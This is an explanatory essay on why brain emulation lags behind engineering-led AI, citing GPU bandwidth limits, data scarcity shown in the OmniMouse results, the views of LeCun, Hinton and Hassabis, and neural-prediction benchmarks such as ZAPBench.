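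Memory also has to be fast. Simulations usually advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and the simplest kind updates every neuron and synapse at each step. A B300 takes 37 milliseconds to read its whole memory once, so a simulation of this kind that filled the memory would run about 370 times slower than a real brain, however fast the arithmetic was.

An event-driven simulation avoids most of this reading by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. If neurons fire four times a second on average, only 0.04% of them fire in any one step, so the GPU reads about 115 megabytes per step instead of 288 gigabytes. That takes 15 microseconds at full speed. It would take longer in practice because the data are scattered around the memory, but running the simulation in real time is possible in principle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that event-driven methods also cut the arithmetic by several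 orders of magnitude, though few GPU simulators support them fully.

The traffic of spikes between chips is harder to reduce. Across thousands of GPUs, even a short delay per message adds up over the 10,000 steps in a simulated second. Links between chips have also improved more slowly than arithmetic or memory. Over the past two decades, peak arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and link bandwidth 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, those rates compound to about 59,000-fold for arithmetic, 110-fold for memory and 29-fold for links.

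## Has brain emulation fallen behind engineering-led AI, and why?

Brain emulation is far behind engineering-led AI as a way to build capable machines. Companies already pay for AI systems that write software, translate text and recognise pictures, while no emulation can do a job that anyone would pay for. But people also study brains to understand how they work and to treat brain diseases, which most AI engineers are not trying to do.

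### Behind at what?

Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks, told IEEE Spectrum that his least favourite description of deep learning is "It works just like the brain". In the interview, which Rough Type excerpts in *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he says neuroscience inspired some parts of his models, but many others came from "theory, intuition, or empirical exploration". A network built this way can be very capable and still add little to what neuroscientists know about neurons.

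David Siegel, co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, said at a 2023 panel of MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines that a model might predict how the stars move without explaining what makes them move (CBMM, 2023). He regards understanding the mind as basic research, like cosmology, that is worth doing even if it never improves a product.

Medicine is also a separate goal. The Human Brain Project's epilepsy models try to show surgeons where a particular patient's seizures start, which a better chatbot doesn't do. In understanding and medicine, emulation has fallen behind its own promises, such as Markram's ten-year timetable, but it isn't competing with AI. The five explanations below therefore concern the goal of building capable machines.

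### A score for every experiment

Engineers can measure an AI system after each change and keep the changes that help. Lecture slides in LeCun's *L'apprentissage Profond* (2016) list error rates on ImageNet, where a network gets five guesses at what a picture shows. The rate fell from 15% for AlexNet in 2012 to 7.3% and 6.6% for two networks in 2014 and 5.7% for another in 2015. Each network was useful as it stood, and the next team learned from it what to try.

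Many teams can search this way at once. Pietro Perona of Caltech and Amazon told the MIT panel that about 50,000 very smart people were trying things out and theorists could not beat such a "massive exploration" with equations.

A program that recognises 85% of pictures is useful, but a brain model may do nothing even if 85% of its details are right. Suppose a brain model depends on ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include gap junctions. If every correct choice raises a score, a team can test the choices one at a time in about ten trials. If the model works only when all ten are right, the team may have to try 1,024 combinations.

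Real emulations can tolerate some simplification. Shiu and colleagues' fly model predicted much of what happens in two circuits, although its neurons were all identical. That was a valuable scientific result, but there is little commercial demand for predictions of when a fly will extend its feeding tube.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that emulation has clearer milestones, such as scanning resolution and simulation speed, than AI, whose capability benchmarks are ambiguous. But these milestones describe the tools and the size of the model, not its behaviour. The Digital Twin Brain, for example, reached 86 billion neurons with largely random wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field has no standard criteria for judging an emulation, and they want tests of how a model behaves in a body and how it responds when researchers disturb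 it.

### Free text and costly recordings

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and has a doctorate in neuroscience, told the MIT panel that five years earlier he would have asked how AI could learn abstract concepts without a body or a simulated world. Large language models learned them from text on the internet instead. Hassabis compared the internet to the coal and oil that powered the Industrial Revolution. People had written the text for their own reasons, so AI companies could collect it cheaply.

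Nobody produces brain data as a by-product of daily life. Researchers need a living animal and a microscope to record the activity of its neurons, and then years of work to map the connections between them. Much of this data is still missing, even for small animals, as the previous section described.

Engineers also have a learning rule that works, backpropagation, and can use it whether or not the brain does anything similar, while people emulating a brain need to know how the brain learns. A perfect scan might capture the connections an animal has already learned, so a copy could perhaps behave normally for a short time without a learning rule. But it could not form lasting memories, and a machine that cannot learn would compete poorly with current AI.

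### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offers a more general explanation in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that 70 years of AI research show that general methods win "by a large margin" if they can use more computation. Researchers prefer to build in their own knowledge of a problem, which helps in the short term. But as computation gets cheaper, methods such as search and learning eventually overtake the hand-built ones, as they did in chess and Go.

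Emulation doesn't clearly belong on either side of this argument. A model full of ion channels and cell types contains a great deal of human knowledge. But Sandberg and Bostrom proposed emulation as a way to copy a brain without understanding how it works, and emulation can make use of a lot of computation.

Brain simulations have grown much larger as computing power has increased over the past decade, but they are no better at doing anything useful. This suggests that a shortage of computation was not what held emulation back. In his 2016 slides, LeCun estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, and suggested that the true requirement is nearer a hundred times that because synapses are complicated. One Nvidia B300 now exceeds the lower figure at its 4-bit peak, and about 70 would reach the higher one. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator for the scale of 100 trillion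 synapses, about twice as many as the Digital Twin Brain has.

Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether larger models help in neuroscience in *OmniMouse*. They trained networks on recordings from 323 sessions, covering 2.3 million neurons in the visual cortex of 73 mice. The networks predicted one second of activity from different kinds of information. The table shows the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, where 1 is a perfect match.

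| Information given to the network | 5 million weights, 8 sessions | 5 million weights, 323 sessions | 80 million weights, 323 sessions | 300 million weights, 323 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier activity | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Earlier activity and the video | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Activity of 256 other neurons | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Activity of 256 other neurons and the video | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

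Using forty times as many sessions improved every score, even for the small network, while increasing the network's size from 80 to 300 million weights improved almost nothing. Willeke and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data limits these models, whereas in language, where data are abundant, larger models have driven much of the progress.

The dataset contains more than 150 billion measurements, about half the number of tokens in GPT-3's training text. But it has only one to three hours of recording per neuron, and much of it is repetitive because neurons often carry similar information. The mice also ran on a wheel with their heads fixed, so the recordings cover a narrow range of behaviour.

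Sutton's argument therefore explains much about AI, where data were plentiful and computation was the limit, but less about emulation, which needs better data before it can use extra computation well.

### Income and staff

Revenue from AI products funds the next generation of AI chips. Sales of AI processors in 2025 were several hundred times the Human Brain Project's ten-year budget. Nobody sells brain emulations, so research on them depends on grants and donors.

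However, emulation researchers can buy the same chips as AI companies. Zanichelli and colleagues report that emulation has moved from specialised supercomputers towards GPUs, and that one GPU can simulate an insect's whole nervous system. Income from products explains why AI advanced so quickly, but is a weaker explanation for emulation's slow progress. A more serious problem for emulation is that language models create no demand for some of the equipment it needs, such as the thousands of electron microscopes that a map of the human brain would require.

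Brain emulation is short of people. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it directly, and probably no more than 5,000 even counting overlapping fields. Perona estimated that AI had at least ten times as many people, and perhaps a hundred times as many.

A field can also be small because its results attract few people. Neural networks were once a niche subject too. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun recalls how he, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio tried to revive interest in them about fifteen years ago. Within 18 months of the first papers showing that deep learning improved speech recognition, he says, practically every speech recogniser on mobile phones used a neural network. Money and staff followed because the method had immediately improved a product. A simulated worm that crawls correctly would be a major scientific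 achievement, but it would not attract money and staff in the same way.

### Would equal funding close the gap?

If a donor gave brain emulation $100 billion, the field would no longer be short of staff or income. It could hire thousands of people and buy all the computing it can use. At the $100 per neuron it costs to map a young zebrafish's connectome, the money would pay for 14 mouse connectomes or just over 1% of a human one. Mouse neurons are harder to trace, so it would pay for fewer than 14 unless the work became cheaper, which it probably would with so much investment.

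Even with more money, some of the data needed for brain emulation would still be missing, because no current method can record every neuron in a living mouse. Money could pay for research into better methods and for experiments on how synapses change, but nobody can say how long either would take.

Of brain emulation's disadvantages, the lack of useful intermediate results is the one that equal funding would do least to fix. If a well-funded team's model mouse failed to behave like a mouse, the team would still have to work out which of many possible errors had caused the failure. Starting with worms and flies could make this easier, but those models would not compete with AI either. AI engineers with the same money would still get a score from each experiment, and often a product.

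### LeCun's aeroplane

In his lecture slides, LeCun argues that engineers building intelligent machines should take inspiration from the brain but not copy it. Copying biology without understanding its principles, he writes, "is doomed to failure". His example is Clément Ader, a French engineer who modelled his aircraft on bats. Ader's *Éole* left the ground in 1890, thirteen years before the Wright brothers flew, but few people outside France have heard of it.

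Aeroplanes stay up by the same principles as birds, but they don't flap their wings or have feathers. LeCun says engineers knew they could leave these out because they had developed a theory of aerodynamics. He asks what the equivalent theory would be for intelligence.

Nobody has found such a theory, which is a problem for LeCun's argument, because AI succeeded anyway. Hassabis told the MIT panel that AI is an "engineering science", in which people must build a system before they can take it apart and understand it. The Wrights' work on flight fits this account better. In 1901 they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift and drag of up to 200 small model wings. Watching birds twist their wingtips also helped them work out how to steer. They succeeded largely because they could test each part separately, which supports the explanation based on measurable trials at least as much as LeCun's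 point about theory.

The comparison also assumes that the goal is to fly. Someone who wants to know how a bird flies, or to mend its broken wing, has to study the bird. An aeroplane needs to do only one thing that birds do, whereas an emulation of a particular person would have to keep that person's memories and habits, which may depend on details that an engineer would leave out.

### Hinton's change of mind

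Hinton went further than LeCun at the 2023 panel. He said he had thought for 50 years that AI would work a bit better if it were a bit more like the brain, but he no longer really believed it. He had changed his mind that spring while thinking about how to make computers more energy-efficient.

He reasoned that digital networks may be a better form of intelligence than brains. Engineers can run many identical copies of a network, and backpropagation seems to pack more knowledge into fewer connections than the brain does. He suggested that evolution could not have produced such systems because they use too much energy.

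Hinton also questioned the common belief that brains learn from fewer examples than artificial neural networks do. He argued that people had been comparing MIT undergraduates, who already know a great deal, with networks that start from nothing. He said the difference is much smaller when a large language model learns a new task from a few examples.

An emulated brain would also be software, so its owner could run many identical copies, but combining what the copies learned would be harder. Networks that train together can average the updates to their shared weights, and no one knows whether the same would work for synapses. If Hinton is right that the brain's learning rule is less efficient than backpropagation, an emulation would inherit that rule and need far more connections than an engineered network of similar ability.

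### What AI took from neuroscience

Both men give neuroscience a lot of credit. Hinton said people explored neural networks only because of the brain, since it had not otherwise seemed very plausible that many simple units could do complicated things by changing their connections. He also traced two later techniques to neuroscience. The function that turns negative totals into zero came from researchers who told him it was a better model of a neuron than the smooth curve he had been using. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, came partly from thinking about neurons that sometimes fail to fire.

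Convolutional networks have a similar origin. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described two kinds of cell in the visual cortex. Simple cells detect a feature, such as an edge, in one place, and complex cells combine the outputs of neighbouring simple cells, so they respond even if the edge moves slightly. LeCun's networks alternate between the same two steps, but he took only the arrangement from biology and used backpropagation to find the weights.

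Hassabis added reinforcement learning and memory replay, in which a system learns again from stored experiences. He thinks the influence of such ideas may have peaked. Hinton named one that has yet to succeed, fast weights, connections that change temporarily with each input. If each input has its own weights, a GPU cannot apply one set to a whole batch, so the hardware lottery may have held back fast weights too.

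This record supports taking inspiration from the brain more than emulating it, since engineers borrowed each idea without copying a whole circuit. It also suggests that detailed brain research could still supply useful ideas, even if no one ever emulates a complete brain.

### Markram's defence of detail

LeCun asks in his slides how anyone can know which biological details are important. Markram's answer was to include as many as possible and find out. With a detailed model, researchers could remove one feature at a time and see what changed, whereas if they started with a simple model, they might never discover what they had left out. When IBM announced a simulation with as many neurons as a cat's cortex in 2009, Markram objected publicly that its neurons were mere points, without branches or realistic ion channels.

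LeCun told Manyika that science usually works by finding a description that leaves out most of the details. The ideal gas law, for example, predicts a gas's pressure from its temperature, volume and quantity, without using the position of each molecule. This works because the molecules are interchangeable. Neurons may be interchangeable enough for some purposes, such as modelling how a seizure spreads, but they are not interchangeable in a brain that has learned something, because memories depend on which neurons connect to which.

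Markram's argument is therefore reasonable, but the rat was the wrong animal to apply it to. Removing a feature from a detailed model is informative only if the model is accurate, and he had too little data on the rat to ensure that. Zanichelli and colleagues now recommend a "detail-first" strategy, in which researchers study worms, young zebrafish and flies to find out which details a faithful model needs before they spend large sums on mammals.

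### Hanson's bet on emulation

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in his 2016 book *The Age of Em* that emulation could reach human-level ability before other kinds of AI. Emulation needs good enough brain scans, models of each type of cell and fast computers, and researchers can improve all three without a theory of intelligence.

His other reason was that AI progress seemed slow. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved towards human ability in the previous 20 years. They typically said 5% to 10%, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, covering the full distance would take 200 to 400 years, while he expected emulation within about a century.

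Hanson's forecast for AI has aged badly because it assumed that progress would continue at the old rate, and deep learning was already breaking that pattern when the book appeared. His description of emulation holds up better, although the worm shows that the cell models are harder to get than his argument suggests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that emulation could still advance if deep learning stalled, because the two face different obstacles. The review attributes to Sandberg and Bostrom an estimate of about a 50% chance of whole-brain emulation by 2064.

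*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) is more optimistic. It considers a coarse model of the mouse brain on neuromorphic hardware feasible within five years, and sets goals of a model based on a primate connectome within ten years and a working digital twin of the human brain within twenty. The five-year estimate is plausible if "coarse" means the right number of neurons with approximate wiring. The later dates deserve the same caution as Markram's, because they depend on data that nobody yet knows how to collect.

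### Predicting neurons without copying them

Some neuroscientists have adopted the engineers' approach. They train a network to predict neurons' activity without requiring it to copy the brain's wiring. For *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang, Fahey and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice. They trained the shared core of their model on eight of the mice, using more than 900 minutes of responses to video. For each new mouse, they kept the core fixed and trained only the parts that account for that animal's eye position, behaviour and individual neurons.

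Sharing the core saved a lot of recording time. The team scored predictions on a scale where 1 is the best any model could do, given the noise in the recordings. Models trained on one mouse alone needed over 60 minutes of data to pass a median score of 0.65 in every mouse tested, while those with the shared core needed less than 30. The model also worked on images unlike its training videos, scoring above 0.55 on drifting striped patterns after only 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching ordinary video.

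The numbers the model learned for each neuron also reflected some anatomy. From them, a simple classifier correctly identified 32% of the neurons' cell types, choosing among 11 types, compared with 9% for guessing. The model had been given no information about the cells' shapes. But Wang and colleagues point out that it covers only part of the mouse's visual system, during passive viewing. It also simulates those neurons rather than emulating them.

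*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models trained on the same recordings from three freely moving mice and differing only in the part that processes the images. Two of the models predicted the neurons about equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. But when the researchers tried to read the tilt of a striped pattern, out of eight possibilities, from each model's internal values, they succeeded 78% of the time with one model and 61% with the other. Better predictors tended to contain more visual information overall, but models with similar scores can still work differently inside, and at most one of these two can work like the mouse.

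*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models predict activity across almost the whole brain of a zebrafish. The models forecast the next 30 seconds of activity in 71,721 neurons from either about four seconds or about four minutes of earlier activity. Most models beat simple averages. With the shorter history, however, only 53 of 120 runs at the end of the 30 seconds still beat a very basic method that repeated each neuron's average response to whatever the fish was seeing.

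With the longer history, a model that looked at each neuron separately did about as well as models that could combine information from many neurons. A brain works through the connections between its neurons, so a forecast that ignores them cannot explain how the brain produces its activity. Lueckmann and colleagues suggest that current methods make too little use of information from multiple neurons, and expect the fish's connectome to help.

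The benchmark's score, the average absolute error, can also favour unrealistic models. Suppose a neuron is active, with a value of 1, in a random 10% of time steps and has a value of 0 in the rest. A model that always predicts zero has an average error of 0.1. A model that predicts activity just as often as the real neuron, but at unrelated times, has a worse error of 0.18, although its activity looks far more realistic. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports an error below 0.02 for the next time step, but this is hard to judge because even a poor model can have a small error if neurons rarely fire. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose additional measures of realism. Brains are also partly random, so even a perfect model would make some errors, and nobody knows how many.

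### AI as a tool for emulation

Engineering-led AI is now also one of the main reasons emulation is advancing. Viren Jain, Srinivas Turaga and Sebastian Seung used a convolutional network to trace neurons in 2007, five years before AlexNet. The network classified each point in a three-dimensional image as cell membrane or not, based on a cube of 7 by 7 by 7 points. LeCun described this in his slides as a standard method by 2016. More recent networks account for much of the fall in the cost of connectomes.

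Jain now helps lead ZAPBench, which used AI to find the neurons in its recordings. People marked about 2,000 cells by hand, and a network trained on those examples found the rest. Emulation researchers also use the software that trains neural networks. It can calculate how a small change to any parameter would affect a model's error, so researchers can adjust thousands of unknown properties of neurons and synapses at the same time.

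AI can now write some of the models as well. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a system that worked on ZAPBench, among other tasks. One program it wrote adjusts each neuron's properties according to that neuron's recent activity, and learns a substitute for the connectome, which researchers had not yet finished. ZAPBench gives such a system a score to improve, as ImageNet did for image recognition. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) uses a simulated zebrafish, whose inner workings are already known, to check whether automated methods find the right mechanism as well as achieve a good score.

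These tools speed up analysis much more than laboratory work. If imaging takes half the time of a mapping project and AI speeds up everything else 84-fold, as PATHFINDER did for proofreading, the project still takes just over half as long as before.
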